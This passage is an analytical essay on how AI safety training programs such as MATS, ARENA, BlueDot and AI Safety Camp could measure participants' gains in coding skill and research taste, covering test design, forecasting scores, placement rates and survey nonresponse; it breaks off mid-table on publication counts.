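Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers, most with at least four years' experience, and had them complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them that runs several operations at once. A random half had access to an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then, without AI, took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library. Shen and Tamkin didn't test writing code, because anyone can now fix a syntax error with a quick query.

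The developers with AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. That is a large difference for a session of about an hour, and the AI group was not significantly faster. Some of its members asked the assistant up to 15 questions or spent over 30 percent of their time writing questions. Shen and Tamkin found that average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent for three patterns of AI use, such as asking for explanations along with code, and from 24 to 39 percent for three others, such as handing over the whole task. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

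A second experiment is more directly useful for designing tests. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students take a quiz on web programming and then build a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their code, and half with a chatbot that offered only short generic examples. Students with higher quiz scores built better games in the chatbot group, but in the agent group nearly everyone's game worked well regardless of quiz score, so the games didn't reveal the differences in skill.

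Those differences reappeared when Balepur and colleagues asked the students questions about their own code, such as what would happen if a certain line changed. More skilled students answered better in both groups, and the agent group did much worse overall. A working capstone project built with an agent is therefore weak evidence that a bootcamp participant has learned to program, but a teacher could learn a lot by asking the participant questions about it for ten minutes.

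Evidence on longer periods is weaker, because researchers can't easily control how people practice for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data didn't show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. After ChatGPT came out, the ratings of users with stronger traces rose slightly less, by about 6 percent of the average gain. This pattern did not clearly hold among people who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that these people used AI to support their practice, while the others more often used it to replace practice, but the data can't confirm this.

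Yao also cites a high school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Access to an ordinary version of ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48 percent but lowered their grades on exams taken without it by 17 percent. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without harming exam results. An organizer who saw only the practice grades would have thought both versions worked.

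### Anthropic's hiring test

Employers have had to rethink their tests for the same reason. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume) describes the test that Anthropic uses to hire performance engineers, who make its models run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip. The test resembled the job, offered far more than four hours of work, and produced a numerical score that anyone could check. More than 1,000 people took it, and they were allowed to use AI.

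In 2025, Claude Opus 4 wrote a faster program within the time limit than almost any candidate. Hume then made a second version of the test that started where the model had begun to struggle and had a two-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result on that version. Hume next tried a problem based on one of his hardest optimizations at work, and Opus 4.5 solved it too, probably because engineers have written about similar problems for years.

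The test that finally worked was a set of odd puzzles in a tiny programming language unlike any in ordinary use. Hume regrets that the new test is much less like the job. He reports that scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work but gives no figures, and Anthropic can't see how the people it rejected would have performed. He also expected that later models might beat the puzzles, and Anthropic has released several models since.

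Colleagues had suggested banning AI from the test. Hume refused, partly because a ban is hard to enforce at home and partly because engineers use AI at work. A training program can enforce a ban more easily because its participants are often in one room, where staff can watch them. It also has a reason to ban AI, since staff want to know what participants learned even if a model could have done the task.

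### Tests that would show an engineering gain

To measure gains in coding skill, a program should give fellows the first test after admission, in the opening week, when nothing depends on the score. Having them retake the test they took as applicants would take less work, but when a program has selected people partly for high scores, regression to the mean will lower their second scores and hide part of any gain.

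One test should ask participants to find mistakes without using AI. They might get a short script for the owl experiment, its results, and an hour to explain why the results can't be trusted. The script could contain five planted errors, such as number sequences that still mention owls, or a comparison model trained for half as long. Researchers do similar work when they check an agent's code, and the test would be hard to pass by memorizing ARENA's exercises. The program would need two versions of equal difficulty. Half the participants should take version A first and half version B, so that an easier second version isn't mistaken for learning.

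A second test should let participants use an agent on a longer piece of real work. One model is RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research and development tasks (cited in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). METR built it to measure the agents, but a program could use the same setup to measure people. It might give participants half a day to make a training run faster without making the model worse, and score them on the training time saved.

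The program should also run the agent alone on each task several times. If the agent alone cuts the training time by 40 percent, and a participant working with it cuts the time by 45 percent, the participant has added little. Both tests must use the same version of the agent, or a new release in the middle of the program will look like a gain in skill. Afterward, each participant should answer questions about their own code without help, as Balepur's students did.

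A bootcamp the size of ARENA has enough participants to detect a moderate average gain between tests taken before and after the program. If gains on a 100-point test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average gain of 30 participants has a standard error of less than 3 points, so a 10-point improvement would be easy to detect. Some of the improvement would come from having taken a similar test before. To estimate how much, the program could pay a few people who are waiting for the next round to take both versions of the test five weeks apart.

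## Tests of research taste

An engineering test can have a clear answer, such as whether a training run got faster, but nobody can judge a choice between two research projects until somebody has spent months on one of them. Even then, nobody knows how the other would have gone. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded Anthropic, thinks this is why taste is hard to learn. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), he writes that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he distinguishes taste from technique, such as training models and programming well, and says taste is probably the harder of the two to develop.

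Olah suggests exercises that give faster but less reliable feedback. In one, researchers write down a list of ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings they disagree with. In another, they watch for other people trying ideas they once had and compare the results with their own expectations. The first exercise checks a researcher's judgment against an expert's opinion and the second against experimental results, and anyone designing a test of taste has to choose between the same two standards.

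### Four parts of taste

Research taste includes at least four kinds of judgment that a program could test separately.

| Judgment | Test task | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting results | Estimate the chance that one method beats another | The experiment's result |
| Ranking proposals | Put several proposals in order | Experts' rankings, or how the projects turned out |
| Scoping | Plan a project for a fixed time and budget | How much the plan changed in practice |
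| Knowing when to stop | Read a project's log up to week four and decide whether to continue | What the team found after week four |

People can be good at one of these and bad at another. A fellow might correctly predict that an experiment will work but not see that the result would be useless, or choose an excellent question but plan a year's work for a three-month program.

Researchers have studied prediction and ranking much more than scoping or stopping. Stopping is awkward to test because nobody knows how an abandoned project would have turned out, so there is no result to check the answer against. A program would have to use projects whose teams carried on, including some that carried on too long. The test would also leave out much of the difficulty, because it is easier to see that a stranger's project is going nowhere than to drop one's own. Olah lists attachment to a research direction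 as a common failure.

### The MATS taste test

MATS tried a direct test of taste when it selected its summer 2026 cohort. Many of its empirical streams had applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction, known as the nanobot scenario. The table uses figures from MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
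|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Among all 393 takers, the test predicted whether a stream ranked the applicant with an AUC of 0.634. The composite score that MATS calculates from applications had an AUC of 0.624 for the same people. The two scores correlated at only 0.03, which is surprising because half of the composite is a rating of research skills. Adding the test to the composite raised the AUC to 0.669, but the confidence interval for that gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095.

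MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts of the work test, so the test measures something fairly consistently. That could be research taste, but it could also be clear writing or skill at using AI.

Like the composite, the test was checked against mentors' rankings, not the quality of applicants' later research. Streams seem to have known the scores, since MATS says they disregarded high scores from applicants flagged for misusing AI. So, as with the coding test, part of the AUC may reflect streams' use of the scores in selection. The summer program has ended, so MATS could now compare the scores with the fellows' work.

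The takers were also self-selected, because only applicants to streams that used the test took it. Their average composite score was 2.68, compared with 2.25 for other applicants at that stage, and streams ranked 26 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the others. MATS thinks this self-selection inflated the test's AUC. But range restriction may have lowered it, as it seems to have lowered the composite's AUC, which was 0.68 among everyone at that stage.

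The applicants flagged for using AI are the biggest problem for the test, because their average score was almost the same as that of applicants given the top grade. Some of them might have done that well alone, but the likelier explanation is that AI can write an excellent answer. MATS can discount the people it catches, but some of the 55 top grades may belong to applicants who used AI unnoticed. A high score on a test taken at home is therefore weak evidence of taste, and a program that wanted to measure gains would need to supervise the test.

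### How far researchers agree

A grader can recognize good taste only if experts broadly agree on what it is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Baig worked on as an Anthropic fellow, measured how much they agree. Its main purpose was to find out whether AI models can predict which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote new proposals, and the final set had three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements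 in pairs and revised their scores. They also said how confident they were.

Before the discussions, when two researchers each had a preference between two proposals, they agreed 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49 percent, but when a researcher reported strong confidence, researchers from the other pair agreed 68 percent of the time.

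Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgments, using only pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the answer key an estimated 77 percent of the time. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. However, a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the benchmark partly tests how well someone can guess that researcher's preferences.

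Low agreement limits any test that uses expert opinion as its answer key. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives

p = [1 + √(2a − 1)]/2

If researchers agree with each other 53 percent of the time, a trainee with perfect taste would match a researcher's choice about 62 percent of the time. A trainee who guessed would match it 50 percent of the time, so all differences in skill would have to fit within those 12 points. With agreement of 77 percent, the trainee with perfect taste would score about 87 percent, which leaves a much wider range for differences in skill, but only on pairs where an expert felt sure.

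Researchers might agree more if the proposals differed more in quality and they had more time to judge them. Almost three quarters of their scores were 2 or 3, so many comparisons were between proposals of similar quality. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and thought this too little for a considered opinion.

More time would remove only some of the disagreement. In the recorded discussions, 17 percent of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, 6 percent because both researchers found the text confusing, and 9 percent because someone didn't know about earlier work. An experiment could settle another 23 percent, which came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, but not the 21 percent in which the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the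 chance of success differently.

Agreement can also reflect a shared mistake. The machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, in a comment Olah includes with his exercises, says that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticism, and that most of his best work was on ideas people first called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we seldom hear from people who ignored their mentors and failed.

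Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models released up to July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60 percent, followed by Kimi K3 at 59 and Grok 4.5 at 58, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41. The test had 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The best of 19 models guessing independently would also score about 60 percent on average. Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, because it improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason and reached 69 percent on pairs of proposals written for different questions. On pairs written for the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to.

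AI seems to have earned top marks on the MATS test, but most models couldn't predict researchers' choices in TASTE. Although the tests involved different tasks and probably different models, the results suggest that a persuasive written evaluation of one research direction is poor evidence that its author can choose well between two directions.

### Predicting which idea wins

Predictions of experimental results can be scored without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and removed the results from their descriptions. The task was to predict which method had performed better on more benchmarks. They gave 45 pairs about language models to 25 researchers, with five researchers on each of five topics. Most of the researchers had published on their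 topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each answer.

The majority vote of the five researchers was right on 48.9 percent of pairs. The most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, was right on 60.0 percent. A system that combined literature search with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs reached 64.4 percent. With only 45 pairs, guessing would often produce anything from 35 to 65 percent, so these differences are less certain than they look. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77 percent of the time.

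The researchers also disagreed with one another about as much as those in TASTE. Each matched their group's majority 75 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if five people tossed coins. Mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work often misled them, so a course could include pairs containing such ideas as practice.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A model got credit for a pair only if it picked the winner in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25 percent. A small model trained on past results scored 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the small model fell to about 46 percent, the same as GPT-5.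 Those pairs may have been harder, because they included ideas with nearly equal results.

These results show that descriptions of methods contain useful clues about which will win, even though the experts predicted the winners poorly. The models improved by studying thousands of past results, which is far more feedback than a fellow gets in three months. Nobody has yet tested whether people improve with the same kind of practice.

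### What happens when researchers carry out an idea

Reviewers' ratings of a proposal may be a poor guide to how the project will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model the other 24. Reviewers had already rated the written ideas, and 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

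| Average rating out of 10 | Experts' ideas | AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before the work | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after the work | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Effectiveness, before the work | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.78 | 4.13 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas clearly higher than the experts' ideas before anyone tried them. After people carried out the ideas, the AI's were rated lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers had often assumed that a method would succeed, but once they could see the results, they noticed missing comparisons and badly chosen measures.

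Within each group, ratings before the work were also barely related to ratings after it. The correlation for the overall rating was 0.16 among the experts' ideas and −0.09 among the AI's. The groups are small enough that the true correlations could be as high as about 0.6 and 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a mentor's score for a proposal as a measure of taste. The same applies to research plans that fellows have written but not carried out.

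The study also suggests a way to test scoping. Six of the AI's ideas called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced them with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the experts' ideas needed that change. Another AI idea needed data that didn't exist. A program could have fellows plan a project for a fixed budget, then have an experienced researcher start the work and record every change the plan needs. Counting the changes wouldn't be enough, because Si and colleagues found about three per idea in both groups, and most only improved the details.

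### A forecasting test for a fellowship

A fellowship could make its own forecasting test. Fellows run many small experiments that never appear in a paper. Before each one, they could write down the method and a yes-or-no question about the result. The program would keep the answers private and use the questions to test the next cohort. A typical question might be whether a model's preference for owls still passes to a second model when the two models come from different developers.

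Participants would answer with a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Ines says 70 percent, she scores 0.09 when the preference is passed on and 0.49 when it isn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

This scoring rule is "proper", meaning that people do best by saying what they believe. If Ines believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is

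(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. If she believes 70 percent and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. Claiming to be certain would raise it to 0.30, and retreating to 50 percent would raise it to 0.25.

The Brier score can improve even if a participant gets no better at picking the right outcome. Suppose Ines starts out giving 70 percent to whichever outcome she favors, but is right only half the time. Her average score is 0.29. If the program teaches her only that she can't predict experiments, she will say 50 percent and improve to 0.25. If she instead learns to be right 60 percent of the time and says 60 percent, she scores 0.24, which is barely better. Knowing the limits of one's judgment is valuable, but a program should also report how often participants favored the right outcome, and make them pick one even when they are unsure.

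The number of questions depends on how many people take the test. If N participants answer m questions before the program and m different ones after it, the average gain in the share of correct answers has a standard error of

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(mN) + s²/N}

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after, and s is the standard deviation of participants' true gains. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain at the usual threshold of significance, a program needs the gain to be about 2.8 standard errors. The table assumes that participants start at 50 percent and that s is 10 points. For a single person, only the first term matters.

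| Participants | True average gain | Questions per person, each time | Time per test at nine minutes a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 385 | 58 hours |
| 30 | 10 points | 18 | 2.7 hours |
| 30 | 5 points | No number is enough | – |
| 120 | 5 points | 18 | 2.7 hours |

The test can therefore measure a cohort's progress, but measuring one fellow's would take too long. A gain of 10 points would be very large, since the best researchers in Wen's study beat the majority vote by only 11. A gain of five points is more realistic, and detecting it would take a full MATS cohort or about four rounds of ARENA. With 30 people, adding questions wouldn't make a smaller gain detectable, because gains vary too much between participants.

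Each participant should get a random selection from a bank of perhaps 240 questions. If everyone answered the same few questions, a simple rule such as "the simpler method usually wins" might happen to work better on the second set than on the first. People who answer the same question also tend to make the same mistake, so 20 or 25 questions each would be safer than 18.

The program should give the test to experienced researchers before relying on it. If they do no better than new fellows, the test doesn't measure anything that research experience teaches. Wen and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility.

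### Short experiments and important problems

A forecasting test can reward the wrong kind of judgment, because someone who predicts small experiments well may still spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. Minor improvements to known methods are also more likely to work than ambitious ideas, so a test based on short-run success could favor them. Boaz Barak, who taught Harvard's course, suggests in a comment collected by Olah that researchers look for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if the result won't sound impressive. The same test could make such a project look like a poor choice.

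Longer-run measures also have problems. *TastyBench* (2025) asks models to predict how quickly papers gain citations, but says citations may be a flawed measure of taste. Citations can reward fashionable topics as well as important ones. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which is about the same benchmark, asked whether human researchers would score well on it. The commenter proposed asking people how to break a new defense, then comparing their ideas with the attack that later worked. This would test people's own ideas as well as their ability to judge other people's, but only if they didn't already know which attack had worked.

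Short-run forecasting is worth measuring, but not as a substitute for judging importance. Choosing an important problem also requires predicting what will work. In the TASTE discussions, researchers disagreed about facts slightly more often than about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. Short experiments also give results early enough for a program to change its teaching.

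A program could test whether fellows who are good at forecasting short experiments are also good at forecasting long-run outcomes. It could add a few long-run questions, such as whether an AI developer will use a method within three years, and compare fellows' scores on the two kinds of question once the three years have passed.

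## Where alumni work and what they publish

Few programs test what participants can do when they leave, but many publish figures on where their alumni work. A job offer is some evidence of skill, since employers usually check applicants' skills before hiring. The value of a placement rate as a measure of skill depends first on whom the program counted and what it counted as success.

### Placement rates

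BlueDot Impact has published one of the most complete records of alumni outcomes, for the alignment course it ran in 2022. It offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of about £440 per student. It judged from their applications that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024, staff surveyed the alumni, looked them up online, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time. That is 36 percent of the 342, though BlueDot reports 37 percent.

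BlueDot then sorted the 105 additional people by what they wrote in their applications. Eighty-five already wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 did later, read their survey answers, and judged that most would not be working in AI safety without the course. In its conclusion it counts all 20, which would put the cost at about £7,500 per person redirected.

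This assumes that people's plans in January 2022 show what they would have done without the course. ChatGPT came out that November, and many people became interested in AI without taking any course. BlueDot also didn't know in 2022 who did the reading, and only some facilitators reported attendance, so the 123 may include people who stopped attending after a week and learned very little.

BlueDot's current claim, that 25 percent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, is much vaguer. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited how 17 programs report their results and found no definition of such a role, no number of graduates and no method behind BlueDot's figure. LASR Labs gives its 90 percent placement rate only in recruitment posts, and Talos gives its 70 percent rate (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations.

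Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR and supports university groups, used a stricter definition. An AI agent searched for past participants who now work full-time in AI safety. Staff checked each one and kept only those at organizations they considered committed to the mission, which left about 80 people. Kairos says in a job advertisement that it has trained more than 1,000, so the rate is about 8 percent. That is probably too low, because staff did not check for people the agent missed and some participants are still students.

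Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. About 80 percent seemed to work in AI safety, and Clay estimated that another 4.5 percent worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay made the first estimate quickly, with the help of AI tools and without a formal definition. The data also include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to do so.

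Of the 647 people, 72 did another fellowship afterward. A program could count them as successes, because they are still in the field, or as people who weren't yet ready for a job. At ERA, 20 percent of fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7 percent at MATS.

| Program | Counted as success | Rate | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Roughly full-time AI safety work in 2024 | 36% | All 342 people offered a place |
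| BlueDot, current claim | "Impactful role" within six months | 25% | Not stated |
| MATS, 2024 survey | Alignment job, internship or independent research | 78% | 72 alumni who answered, out of about 157 |
| MATS, current claim | Works directly in AI safety or security | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 |
| Nine fellowships | Works in AI safety, judged by eye | About 80% | 647 people with LinkedIn profiles |
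| Kairos | Full-time job at a core AI safety organization | About 8% | More than 1,000 people trained |
| Anthropic | Full-time AI safety job at Anthropic | Over 35% | Fellows from past cohorts |

The share of alumni working in alignment can depend heavily on how "working in alignment" is defined. In MATS's 2024 survey, 49 percent of respondents had a job or internship in alignment, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently. Counting the independent researchers raises the share from 49 to 78 percent.

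Some programs publish names or totals instead of rates. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of its more than 200 fellows, with their employers. It places one at GovAI, but according to her profile on the same page, she has moved to Microsoft. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that at least 15 members of their student group found roles in AI safety that year. They call it an outlier year and don't say how many members were looking.

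### Alumni who don't answer

MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programs shows how much nonresponse can matter. Seventy-two people answered, or 46 percent, so about 85 of the roughly 157 alumni didn't.

Of the 72 who did, 56 worked on alignment. If none of the other 85 did, the rate for all alumni was 56/157, or 36 percent. If all of them did, it was 141/157, or 90 percent. In general,

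overall rate = rp + (1 − r)q

where r is the response rate, p is the success rate among people who answered, and q is the rate among people who didn't. Nobody knows q, but it has to be between 0 and 1. If the alumni who didn't answer were half as likely to work on alignment, q is 0.39 and the overall rate is 57 percent. The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates is always 1 − r, here 54 points. A larger program would have the same gap unless a larger share of its alumni answered.

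The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme, and a later survey allows a rough check. MATS analyzed 106 of the 123 replies to its late-2025 alumni survey and gave no response rate. It also tracks alumni's publications whether or not they answer surveys. Among alumni whose last cohort was between 5.0 and 7.1, 49 of 63 survey respondents (78 percent) reported a publication since MATS, and the tracker found at least one publication for 146 of 199 (73 percent).

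The people who answered were therefore only slightly more likely to have published. The real difference may be larger, because the tracker had several more months to find papers. Still, if employment follows a similar pattern, the rate for all alumni in 2024 was closer to 78 percent than to 36. But it may not, since someone can publish a paper and then leave the field.

The employment figures from the 2025 survey are too inconsistent to settle where alumni work. The totals across cohorts are 95 percent of respondents at AI safety organizations and 81 percent at leading AI companies. These groups might overlap, if a job on an AI company's safety team counts as both. But that wouldn't explain why MATS's summary gives a range for safety organizations that starts at 50 percent when no cohort in its table is below 83 percent.

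In a recruitment notice for summer 2026, MATS says that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. MATS doesn't say in the notice how it got the figure. If it looked up all of these alumni, those who didn't answer the 2024 survey were probably about as likely to stay in the field as those who did. Kidd wrote in the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

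The audit also prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only for a funding application. According to ML4Good's comment on the audit, the assessment gives the survey's response rate, estimates results for alumni who didn't answer, and reports the full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it sent the survey, so it couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterward.

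### The AI Safety Camp assessment

AI Safety Camp is the only program in the audit that paid outsiders for an assessment and published the result in full. It paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000. Holton and Yagudin tried to count the people who became AI safety researchers but would not have done so without the camp. Holton investigated independently, but Arb's two directors had attended the camp and could comment before publication. One of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the assessment as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced.

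The assessment starts from a simple model of how much a research field produces:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity per researcher × allocation

Allocation, scored from 0 to 1, measures how well the field matches people to projects. Holton and Yagudin thought a camp this short probably couldn't change effort, productivity or allocation for long, and they found all three hard to measure, so they counted only new researchers. Their assessment is therefore a study of career changes, in which they mostly assumed the camp had no lasting effect on skill.

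The data came from a survey and a search for participants' careers and publications. Twenty-four people, about a tenth of everyone who had attended, answered the survey. The search covered 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and had ended long enough ago for people to publish.

Holton and Yagudin first looked for people who had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, ignoring papers from the camp project itself. They found 21, then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight.

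| Who counts as a new researcher | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| The same, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same, if nobody who didn't answer would have | 4 of 249 | 2% |

They considered 8 percent the most reasonable figure and were 70 percent confident that the true rate was between 5 and 10 percent. The rate is less certain than that may sound, because sampling error alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent for eight successes among 101 people.

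The count of eight could also be too high or too low. It may include people with no research experience who were about to enter the field anyway, and Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts people who are already interested. The method would also miss an experienced physicist whom the camp persuaded to change fields, or an engineer who took a safety job and never published. In the survey, another eight people said they were already heading toward alignment research but the camp had nudged them further.

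The estimated cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher is misleading. It assumes 100 participants a year and uses the organizers' proposed yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000. With the small budget, each new researcher costs $6,000 if 10 percent of participants become researchers and $12,000 if 5 percent do. With the large budget, the cost is $30,000 or $60,000. The published range combines the higher cost on the small budget with the lower cost on the large one. A funder who knows the budget can use the two figures for that budget instead.

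For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, spent an average of $53,000 a year on each person it paid to learn new skills. The camp is much cheaper with the small budget, even if every one of those grants produced a researcher, but it might not be cheaper with the large budget.

Kidd objected that counting new researchers misses the main purpose of a program like MATS, which is to get people who might enter the field anyway to do good work sooner. He also pointed out that credit is hard to divide when someone attends AI Safety Camp and then MATS, as one commenter did before receiving a grant for independent research.

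Another alumnus said the camp had mainly provided social encouragement and made the choice less uncertain. They guessed that about a quarter of their cohort needed this. Such support can help someone start a research career without improving their research skills.

### What a job says about skill

Someone who passes a demanding work test and gets the job can probably do that kind of work, though they may have been able to do it before the program. Because employers hire from a limited pool, safety teams that expand quickly may take people they would have turned down two years earlier, which raises every program's placement rate.

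No employer had assessed the 21 independent researchers in MATS's 2024 survey for their current work. Some had probably convinced a funder, but funders usually assess researchers less directly than teammates do. The people outside alignment were not necessarily less skilled. One had taken an academic research job on other topics and still thought about alignment in their spare time.

Alumni can find work in the field even when the program was a poor way to learn a particular skill. One respondent thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another would probably have spent more time learning to code without the program. Both could still count as successful placements.

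Some evidence from other fields suggests that placements are valuable in themselves. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) used American tax records to estimate how workforce training programs affect earnings, and checked its method against 37 randomized trials. Programs that placed more participants in jobs in their target sector produced the largest earnings gains, which lasted even after people left those first jobs.

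One explanation is that people learn a lot in their first job and use it in the next. If that also happens in alignment, a fellowship that gets Ines onto a testing team a year early may make her a better researcher even if she learned little in the fellowship. But many fellows have better alternatives than the typical person in a workforce program. Kidd says many left highly paid industry jobs to attend MATS, so a placement may change less for them.

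### What alumni think helped them

Programs can also ask alumni what made the difference. In the late 2025 survey, MATS asked how the program had contributed to their outcomes.

| What helped | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections from MATS | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
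| Other | 6 |

MATS's summary says that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni name skill less often, but skill tops the table. MATS may mean that résumé, connections and references together outnumber skill, which they do, by 75 choices to 32, although one person could choose several. That comparison depends on how MATS divided the options. If it had listed coding, research taste and writing separately, skill would probably have received more choices too.

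The 2024 survey gave a similar result. MATS asked alumni who had got past a first round of job interviews how the program had helped them. Research or technical skill was chosen by 49 percent, and credentials that employers could easily recognize by 38 percent. Only 8 percent said MATS had not contributed.

Alumni can't easily judge some of this, because employers rarely explain why they invited someone to an interview. If Ines got her interview because of the fellowship's name, she might still give all the credit to the skill she showed during it.

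The surveys still make it unlikely that skill had no part in it. If fellows thought they had spent three months just getting a credential, they would have little reason to put skill first in an anonymous survey, though MATS doesn't say whether its survey was anonymous. Evaluators would learn more by asking fellows for an example, such as a task in the interview that they could not have done before the fellowship, and then checking whether the examples were believable.

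### Publications

Programs also report how many fellows publish. Over 65 percent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68 percent of alumni had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where authors don't need a reviewer's approval. In addition, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS doesn't report the two answers separately, so the 78 percent may include people who think their publication would most likely have happened anyway.

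A paper is better evidence than a job in one respect, because anyone can read it and judge the work. But a publication rate doesn't show how the authors divided the work. If four LASR Labs teams of four each finish a paper, all 16 fellows have published, including any who contributed little. MATS's figures have a similar limitation. In an announcement for its summer 2026 program, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, or about one paper for every three fellows.

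Mentors contribute too, often by proposing the research question, which requires the most research taste. A fellow who does good work on an idea that an Anthropic mentor pitched has shown research engineering skill and perhaps communication skill, but not necessarily the ability to think of the question. For AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin avoided much of this problem by counting only publications unrelated to the camp project. A paper that a fellow leads two years later, without the old mentor as a co-author, is much better evidence of independence.

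But papers take time, so recent cohorts look unproductive. The next table uses figures from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* It counts each person under the last cohort they attended, and cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to be the funded extensions.

| Last cohort | Alumni tracked | With at least one publication | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 33.0 |
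| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 37.8 |
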